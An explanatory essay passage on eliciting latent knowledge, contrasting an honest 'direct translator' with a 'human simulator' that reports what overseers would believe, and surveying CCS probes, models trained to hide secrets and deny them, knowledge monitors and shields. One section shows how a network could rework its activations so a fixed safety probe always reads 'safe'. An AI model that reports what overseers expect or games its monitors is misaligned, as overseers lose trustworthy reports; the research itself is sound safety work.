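At least two reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's model of the world that correspond to the diamond's location and answers from their values. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, so they have the same training loss. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

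### Two reporters for the lamps

The lamps show the same problem on a small scale. Suppose an overseer can see the lamps only on a screen. Sometimes the picture of the second lamp freezes, and the lamp then looks lit whether or not it is. Whenever the lamps on the screen match, the overseer concludes that the door is safe. The agent sees both the lamps and the screen, and its network stores two numbers: t is 1 if the lamps match, and h is 1 if the lamps on the screen match.

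| Lamps | Screen | Door | Translator (reads t) | Simulator (reads h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | safe | safe | safe |
| 01 | 01 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 10 | 10 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 11 | 11 | safe | safe | safe |
| 00 | 01 (frozen) | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 10 | 11 (frozen) | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

The overseer can supply correct labels only for the first four rows, and both reporters get all of these right.

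K does not distinguish between the two reporters. In the last row, the agent's history settles both that the door is unsafe and that the overseer will think it is safe, so the agent knows both in the sense of K. Each reporter's answer is a function of the agent's state, so adding it to the state splits no cell and changes nothing that the agent knows. Mutual information is unchanged for the same reason, and a linear probe can read t as easily as h. The simulator is an unsound knowledge algorithm because it answers "safe" in the last row, but only someone who can check the door while the screen is frozen would find that out.

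Training may also produce a mixture. Any reporter that outputs w × t + (1 − w) × h fits the first four rows perfectly, and in the last row it outputs 1 − w. If the reporter's weights start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error against the overseer's labels finds the smallest weights that fit. With the same labels, the reporter then outputs 0.8 ("safe") in the last row if the network stores h at twice the scale of t, and 0.2 ("unsafe") if it stores t at twice the scale of h.

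### What an honest report should match

An honest reporter should output what the predictor represents, which can include things the predictor doesn't know in the sense of K and leave out things it does. As with the lamps, a predictor with random weights knows in this sense of any theft that its inputs settle, although nothing inside it represents the theft.

A trained predictor may track a theft and base its forecasts on it without knowing of it in the sense of K, because a rare accident that leaves no trace in the history could still foil the thief. It may also represent a theft that never happens, perhaps because a fake alarm fooled it, and the direct translator would then give a wrong answer too. Christiano and colleagues accept such errors and ask only that the model not give an answer when it unambiguously knows a better one.

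Christiano and colleagues list signs that together make a strong case that a model knows something, without formally defining "knows". The question should concern something concrete in the world with observable effects, and the model should be able to predict how people talk about it. Some feature of the model's computation should track the fact and cause the model to do better at its task. This last condition excludes the random predictor, and it resembles what researchers test when they edit Othello-GPT's board. Christiano and colleagues think a sharper definition can wait, because every method they considered fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew.

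### Trying to rule out the simulator

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a training method that would work regardless of how the predictor computes its forecasts. It uses a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a possible predictor for which that method could produce a dishonest reporter.

In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find, and the operator exploits one that the observers overlook. A reporter that imitates the observers would then disagree with the label. But a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred flaws, would match the labels as well as the translator does and still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could extend what people understand,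 but they might need far more computation to explain what the predictor has learned than the predictor needed to learn it.

Other proposals penalise features that the simulator should have and the translator should lack. A penalty on complexity might favour the translator, because it only has to locate a few concepts, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world. However, the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's model grows larger and stranger, while the simulator stays the same size. A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues find it more promising because the translator can reuse the predictor's computations.

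A third penalty applies to reporters that depend on late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to work out whether the thief takes the diamond before it can finish the video, so an honest reporter could answer early. The breaker counters with a thief who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the predictor has represented the rigged camera, a reporter can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter penalized for relying on later stages could therefore learn to say "safe" at that point.

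No method handled every counterexample. Christiano still put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent. A prize competition later drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and the Alignment Research Center awarded $70,000 to eight of them. The center's more recent post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a hoped-for method that would start by detecting structure as training adds it to the model.

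### Searching without labels

Human labels make the simulator attractive, so one response is to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For each yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and records the language model's hidden state at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between the two states is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and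 p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to give every text a probability of one half, so the second term rewards confidence. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example, and a value above one half counts as "Yes".

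The loss does not determine which side of one half means "Yes", so for their evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate on the test questions.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten. CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on the correct labels. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to lead the models into imitating the mistakes. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. CCS stayed accurate on UnifiedQA's hidden states (82.1 per cent before, 83.8 after), so a linear probe could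 still read answers from them that the model no longer gave.

### Other features are consistent too

The CCS loss measures only whether the probe treats the two answers to a question as opposites. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this is not enough to identify truth. Let f be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe that sets p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f has zero loss and answers every question with f. In the frozen-screen example, t and h would both have zero loss.

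A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the probe's answer but leaves the first term of the loss at 0.01. The second term drops from 0.04 to 0.01, which Farquhar and colleagues consider an unmotivated bias towards low probabilities. Once they correct it, the loss is the same before and after the swap. Swapping the answers to the right set of questions can therefore turn a truth probe into a probe for any other property without changing the corrected loss.

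The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments comparing CCS with two standard ways of finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random. All three methods fell to chance accuracy (50 per cent) on the reviews. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The results of CCS varied with its random starting weights, and in a substantial number of runs it separated the two words perfectly.

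In a more realistic version, the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, the task was to classify short texts by topic, and the prompt described Alice's general attitude toward companies without stating her opinion of each text. On texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes learned her opinion.

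The film-review prompt called Alice an expert with whom everyone always agrees, so the model could reasonably predict that the text would continue with her view. If the probes detected that prediction, they found what a person in the story would say, which is the human simulator's answer. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to affect later methods too, because a simulated character's opinions are about as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

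They also found that CCS and PCA made similar predictions, which suggests that the consistency requirement had little effect on CCS's predictions. The choice of contrast pairs and the subtraction of the averages may matter more. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and that CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, which it may not be.

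### Models with known secrets

To test any of these methods, researchers need models whose answers differ from what they represent, and they need to know the right answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, built such models by fine-tuning on 12 datasets so that the models made systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

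This is better evidence than a test on ordinary errors, because the models answered correctly without "Bob" and so had some way of finding the right answer. But the best probe used logistic regression, which learns from labelled examples, and nobody can label the cases that matter for the vault. The experiment shows that a probe can read the correct answer from a model that outputs a different one, but it leaves open how to find that answer when the people supplying the labels would be wrong.

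The models in Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, withhold a fact instead of misstating it. The researchers trained three kinds:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- One obeys an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, but never reveals what the instruction was.
- One gives advice that suits a user of a particular gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.

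They first checked that each model used its secret. The third model, for example, answered multiple-choice questions whose correct answers depended on the user's gender. It did far better than the original model, and about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the gender.

K gives odd results for these models. If the conversation is the local state, the third model does not know the user's gender, because the same conversation could come from a man or a woman. Yet the model relies on a learned assumption about the user's gender in every answer. If the assumption is "female" and the user is a man, the model represents something false. In the Base64 case, K attributes too much knowledge. The encoded text determines the instruction, so under K any model that reads the prompt knows the instruction, even if it cannot decode Base64.

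Cywiński and colleagues then had a smaller language model act as an auditor and try to guess each secret using various techniques. They chose an auditor that could not decode Base64, so that the Base64 test would not be trivial. The most effective techniques used only text. The researchers wrote the first words of the reply for the model with the secret, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, or they had it write the user's next message instead of its own. Methods that read the model's activations also helped consistently, but less. One converts the state at a middle layer directly into predictions of the next word, and another breaks activations into features that people can interpret.

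These results come from models with one planted secret each, and the researchers told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. The vault case is harder for such techniques because, if we make a model continue the words "The diamond is", we learn which continuation the model gives a high probability, and that may be what a person who had seen the video would write.

### Recent claims

*Inside-Out* defines a model's knowledge as hidden to the extent that a score based on its internal state ranks correct answers above wrong ones better than a score based on its output does. Suppose a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones. If the internal score ranks the correct answer first, it gets all four comparisons right. If the output score ranks two wrong answers above the correct one, it gets only two right, and the gap of two comparisons measures the hidden knowledge. Because the scoring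 method has to work across questions, a high score is hard to get by accident. But if researchers fit the internal score to human labels, they again have to ask whether it tracks the truth or what people would say.

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that one scoring method should serve many questions. It attributes latent knowledge of an answer to a model if the model's output is wrong but some linear function of the activations at some layer scores the correct answer above every other candidate. With two candidate answers, such a function exists whenever their activations differ. If u is the state after "safe" and v the state after "unsafe", the dot product with u − v is always higher for u. The dot product with v − u is always higher for v, so the same activations would equally support the wrong answer. Since transformers almost always give different texts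 different states, even a random network meets the definition for any two-answer question that it gets wrong. The definition therefore over-attributes knowledge in the same way as K.

The method has a similar flaw. It takes the correct answer as an input, finds features that make that answer more probable, and adds them to the activations. Park and colleagues report that the model then often gives the correct answer. A natural control would be to supply a wrong answer and see whether the method elicits it just as easily, but they don't report one. They claim average accuracies of 84.7 per cent for MechELK, 78.5 for CCS and 75.6 for direct probing, but their main results average about 83.4, 74.0 and 68.4. They also misattribute CCS to Mallen and colleagues. The study is weak evidence that anyone can elicit latent knowledge, and it doesn't address the vault, where nobody has the correct answer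 to supply.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to change what the model learns to imitate. During training, they tell the model how reliable its evaluator is, and when they use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in training. In one of two small experiments, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting it, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt later described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions. The results varied widely, and in three of the nine training runs the model did not learn to use the descriptions.

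The model had also been trained on cases that reward honesty. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it, and the description given to the model specified when this was so. In the vault, no training case rewards an answer that contradicts what people believe. For the frozen screen, the equivalent would be training the reporter partly with overseers who can see the lamps, but the problem assumes we have no such overseers.

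## Rules that let an agent act only on what it knows

An overseer who cannot rely on an agent's reports can still restrict what the agent does. For the lamp agent, the obvious rule is to open the door only if it knows that the door is safe. Suppose that "knows" means K, that the local state is the full observation history, and that the system consists of the four runs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The table shows how the rule applies to four policies.

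| The agent opens the door | Runs where it opens | Runs where it opens without knowing that the door is safe | Obeys the rule in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| when the lamps agree | 00, 11 | none | yes |
| when both lamps are lit | 11 | none | yes |
| always | all four | 01, 10 | no |
| when the second lamp is lit | 01, 11 | 01 | no |

The agent that opens the door when both lamps are lit obeys the rule without working out whether the lamps agree. It leaves a safe door shut in run 00, which the rule allows because it only limits when the agent may open the door.

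A policy can also satisfy the rule by accident. A policy specifies whether to open the door after each of the four histories, so there are 16 possible policies. Four of them obey the rule, including the one that never opens the door, so a policy picked at random would obey it one time in four.

### Knowing and never being wrong

In the table, the agents break the rule in exactly the runs where they open an unsafe door, which follows from the definition of K. Take any deterministic policy that chooses its action from the agent's local state, and let the system contain exactly the runs that this policy can produce.

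- Suppose the agent obeys the rule in every run. Whenever it opens the door, K "the door is safe" holds. K p is never true when p is false, so the door is safe.
- Suppose instead that the agent never opens an unsafe door. Take a point where it opens the door, and any other point with the same local state. The same state leads to the same action, so the agent opens the door there too, and the door must be safe there. The door is therefore safe at every point with this local state, so the agent knows that it is safe.

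The agent therefore obeys the rule in all runs exactly when it never opens an unsafe door. The second half of the argument is an instance of the *knowledge of preconditions* principle, which says that if a fact is a necessary condition for an action, so is the agent's knowledge of that fact. Moses (2016) proves the principle in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* for any action that the agent's local state determines. His example is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it has to turn her away. The bank's specification does not mention knowledge, but a machine that paid her would also pay a customer without enough money in the same situation.

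The proof requires only that the local state determines the action. Using the full history, the activations or just the chosen action as the state therefore doesn't change whether a policy ever breaks the rule, although it may change the number of violations. The agent that opens the door when the second lamp is lit breaks the rule only in run 01 if the state is the full history. If the state is the second lamp alone, the agent never knows that the door is safe, so it also breaks the rule in run 11.

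The two requirements differ when the analyst's state leaves out something the policy uses. Suppose the agent opens a door when the lamps agree, but the analyst overlooks the memory cell that records the first lamp and counts only the second lamp as the state. The agent never opens an unsafe door, yet by her account it breaks the rule every time it opens a door.

They also differ when K ranges over runs that the policy cannot produce. Suppose an agent walks to the door only when the lamps agree, forgets both lamps on the way, and opens the door when it gets there. If K ranges over only the agent's own runs, the agent knows at the door that the door is safe, because it gets there only when the lamps agree. If the analyst adds the runs of another agent that walks to the door regardless of the lamps, the same local state also occurs at unsafe doors, so the forgetful agent breaks the rule even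 though its behavior hasn't changed. Similarly, the agent that compares the lamps breaks the rule if the analyst adds runs with the rare fault, even in a building where no door has the fault.

Moses gives a similar example with four computers in a line, each holding a number. The computer at one end holds 75 and must print the largest of the four numbers. Its neighbour sends it the number 100. This message settles that 100 is the largest if every computer passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received, but not if the computers may send only their own numbers. So what an agent knows depends on the policies the analyst assumes the others follow.

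The principle extends to groups. Moses proves that if two agents must open a door together, and only when it is safe, they must have common knowledge that it is safe. If a second agent may walk through only after the first has opened the door, the second must know that the first knew the door was safe. It need not have seen the lamps, because the open door is enough evidence if the first agent obeys its rule in every run. The proof for ordered actions also assumes that each agent remembers its own action and that the door stays safe.

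### What the rule can certify

A designer who only wants to prevent unsafe openings can leave knowledge out of the rule. K is more useful to her when she chooses the agent's sensors and memory. Suppose that after some history the agent does not know that the door is safe. Then the same history occurs in some run where the door is unsafe. Any policy that opens the door after this history also opens it in that run, so no policy based on these observations can open the door at that point and be safe in every modelled run.

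If somebody covers the first lamp, for example, the only policy that obeys the rule is never to open the door, and this remains true however long the agent trains, unless the lamp is uncovered. If the agent sees both lamps but remembers only whether both were lit, the designer has to give it more memory before it can safely open the door in run 00.

Moses divides the designer's work into making the necessary information available to the agent and ensuring that the agent detects that it has this information. K, applied to the full history, can show whether the information is available, but not whether or how the agent detects anything. Moses points out that, by the same definition, a bedside lamp's switch in the "off" position knows that the lamp is not lit. A network with random weights that happened to open the door only after "on, on" would also obey the rule.

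### Proving that a network obeys the rule

Since the rule is equivalent to never opening an unsafe door, software can check it without the K operator. Including K makes *model checking*, which tests whether every run of a modelled system has some property, take much more computation. According to Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), model checking for ordinary temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, so it can be done with memory that grows only polynomially. With K in the logic, the computation required is in general non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds it.

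In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) check temporal properties of agents controlled by recurrent networks in partially observable environments. Their program first calculates bounds on each number in the network and the environment at each step. This is fast, but it treats the numbers as if they varied independently, so it may fail to prove a property that is true.

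The lamp network illustrates the problem. It opens the door when its safety readout, 1 − x1 − x2 + 2z, is above ½. To prove that it never opens an unsafe door, Hosseini and colleagues' program would have to show that the readout stays at or below ½ whenever the lamps differ. Taken separately, x1, x2 and z each lie between 0 and 1, so interval calculations allow a readout from −1 to 3, which is too wide a range to prove this. If interval calculations fail, the program solves the constraints exactly. Here it would use the fact that x1 + x2 = 1 whenever the lamps differ, so z and the readout are both 0 and the door stays shut.

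To prove that a property holds forever, the program looks for a set of states that contains every starting state, that the system can never leave, and in which the property always holds. Hosseini and colleagues applied this method to the cart-pole task, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units would balance the pole indefinitely. With a single layer of 32 units, the program took 41 seconds to prove that the pole stays within 4.5 degrees of upright. It timed out after 10,000 seconds at limits of 6 and 18 degrees, although a pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within those limits.

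In a moon-landing task, checking the tilt of the lander at the tenth step took between 396 and 553 seconds for a network with two layers of 32 units, compared with between 1,392 and 2,241 seconds using the exact method alone. These experiments used networks with 8 to 32 units per layer, whereas a single last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. The method also requires the network and environment to be piecewise linear, or describable by straight-line segments. Hosseini and colleagues therefore approximated the trigonometric functions in their environments, and the proofs apply to the approximations. They also prove that no algorithm can settle every question about an unlimited future. A proof covers only the runs in the model, so if the model leaves out the possibility of a faulty door, the agent may still open one.

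A further problem is that language models usually choose their words at random. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify, verify and enforce such rules, notes that this breaks classical assumptions and makes safety a matter of probability. A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero. If the agent samples from all of them, it has some chance of opening the door after any history, including "on, off". Some run, however unlikely, therefore contains an unsafe opening, so the agent breaks the rule. The overseer can allow a small probability of unsafe openings or block the action from outside the model.

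### Monitors that know on the agent's behalf

In an ordinary program, a designer can write the test for knowledge into the code. Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022), in *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define a programming language in which a program can be made to continue only if a given agent knows a given fact. They translate questions about such programs into formulas that automatic solvers can check, and used this method to verify the dining cryptographers protocol and a logic puzzle about a birthday. A trained network has no line of code where a designer could put the test, but she can put it in software between the network and the door.

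Bollig describes how to build a *knowledge monitor* from a finite model of the system. The monitor keeps a list of every state the observations so far allow, which he calls a *belief set*. It reports that the observer knows a fact if the fact holds in every state on the list. For the lamps, the list holds the runs that fit the history so far, so the monitor allows the door to open only once the second lamp has matched the first. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) describes monitors in general as reaching a verdict only when every execution compatible with the observations justifies it.

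Any network behind such a monitor obeys the rule. An agent that always tries to open the door then behaves exactly like one that opens it when the lamps agree, although only the monitor compares the lamps. An agent that tries whenever the second lamp is lit succeeds only in run 11.

The monitor for the lamps needs seven belief sets. In general, a model with n states may need up to 2ⁿ. A world of 20 lamps has about a million states, so a designer could not list all the possible belief sets in advance. The monitor could instead update only its current belief set, but that set might still contain a million states.

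The monitor also depends on the model. If the model allows any event at any time, the monitor knows only what it has observed directly, so it would never allow the door to open. If the model leaves out the fault, the monitor will open a faulty door. Bollig shows how to check in advance whether an observer will ever learn of a fault. In one of his examples, the observations are always the same whether or not the fault has occurred, so no monitor can detect it. In another, a warning signal always follows a fault, but the delay has no limit. The observer eventually learns of every fault but never knows that there is none, so an agent that waited to know this would wait forever.

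Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, build similar software, called a *shield*, for agents that learn from rewards. A shield also tracks every state that the history allows, but it looks further ahead. It blocks an action if any resulting state is unsafe, or if the agent could then no longer be sure of avoiding an unsafe state. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The number of possible belief sets again grows exponentially with the number of states, so they divide the environment into parts, such as the quarters of a grid, and give each part its own shield. They report that this keeps agents safe in environments a hundred times larger than other model-based methods can handle.

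Software that checks which evidence an agent has gathered, without modelling all the runs, scales further but guarantees less. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models that repair software. For each task, a language model lists what the agent should examine before it edits code or submits a repair, such as every function that calls the one it wants to change. Ordinary code then checks the agent's record of commands and outputs, and delays the edit or submission if something is missing, but only a limited number of times. On 500 repair tasks, these checks raised the share solved at the first attempt by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the software around it, and agents used fewer tokens on average.

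Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still misinterpret the evidence. In the lamp example, the equivalent rule would require the agent to look at both lamps before opening the door. An agent that always opens the door after looking at both would obey this rule even in run 10.

### Rules about what the agent computes

Proofs and monitors can prevent unsafe openings in the modelled runs without requiring the network to work anything out. An overseer may want the network to work things out itself, for example because she expects to use it in buildings nobody has modelled. She could then replace K in the rule with a more demanding notion of knowledge.

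A rule based on algorithmic knowledge lets the agent open the door only if it answers "Yes" to the question "Is the door safe?" To check compliance, the overseer asks the question at every opening. But a knowledge algorithm need not be sound, so an agent that always opens the door and always answers "Yes" obeys the rule. The overseer therefore also has to require soundness. To test it, she has to compare the answers with the door's actual state, including in situations where the agent does not try to open it. If the algorithm is sound, a "Yes" guarantees that the door is safe in the modelled runs.

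Even then, the answer may play no part in the decision. Suppose an agent opens when both lamps are lit, and answers "Yes" if it has decided to open and "?" otherwise. It is sound, although it doesn't compare the lamps. Asking the question can also change the result, because a language model that has to write out an answer may make a comparison it would otherwise have skipped.

A probe rule lets the agent open the door only if a probe reads "safe" from its activations. The evidence of compliance would be the probe's output at every opening, plus tests showing that the probe is accurate on new cases and too simple to compare the lamps itself. A linear probe meets the last condition. But a network can learn to make a fixed probe output "safe" when the door is unsafe. Suppose developers fix the readout 1 − x1 − x2 + 2z and penalise the agent for opening the door when the readout is below ½. The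 network can avoid the penalty by changing what it stores in z from "both lit" to the average of the two lamps. The readout is then 1 − x1 − x2 + (x1 + x2) = 1 in every run, so the agent can always open the door. A new linear probe would extract 0 bits about safety from these activations, which would expose the problem, so the overseer has to train a new probe whenever the network changes. She also needs correct labels, which people watching a screen that sometimes freezes cannot always supply.

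The agent may open the door only if an internal representation of safety causes it to. To test this, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the agent's decision changes accordingly. Adding the probe's direction to the activations can give a misleading result because it also changes z. A better edit in run 01 is to set the stored value of the second lamp to 0 and leave z alone. This raises the safety readout from 0 to 1, so a network that acts on the readout opens the door, while one that acts on "both lit" keeps waiting.

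A network could still pass with the wrong representation. If it acts on whether the lamps match on the screen, editing the number that encodes this changes its decision just as editing a representation of safety would. Researchers can tell the two apart only by giving the lamps and the screen conflicting values inside the network. They can do this before any screen has frozen, so the test can reveal a weakness that no run in the model would expose.

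The causal rule is also stricter than the K rule with an agent that is right by luck. The agent that always opens the door breaks the causal rule even in runs 00 and 11, because no representation of safety affects its actions. An overseer who wants to know whether the agent took care will therefore prefer the causal rule.

But the causal rule does not guarantee safety, because an agent can comply while acting on a wrong representation, as when the lamps agree but a faulty door is unsafe. If the overseer wants both safety and care, she needs a separate rule against opening unsafe doors. A monitor with an accurate model can enforce that rule at every opening. Researchers, however, can test the representation's causal role only on a sample of situations, and they must repeat the tests whenever further training changes the weights.
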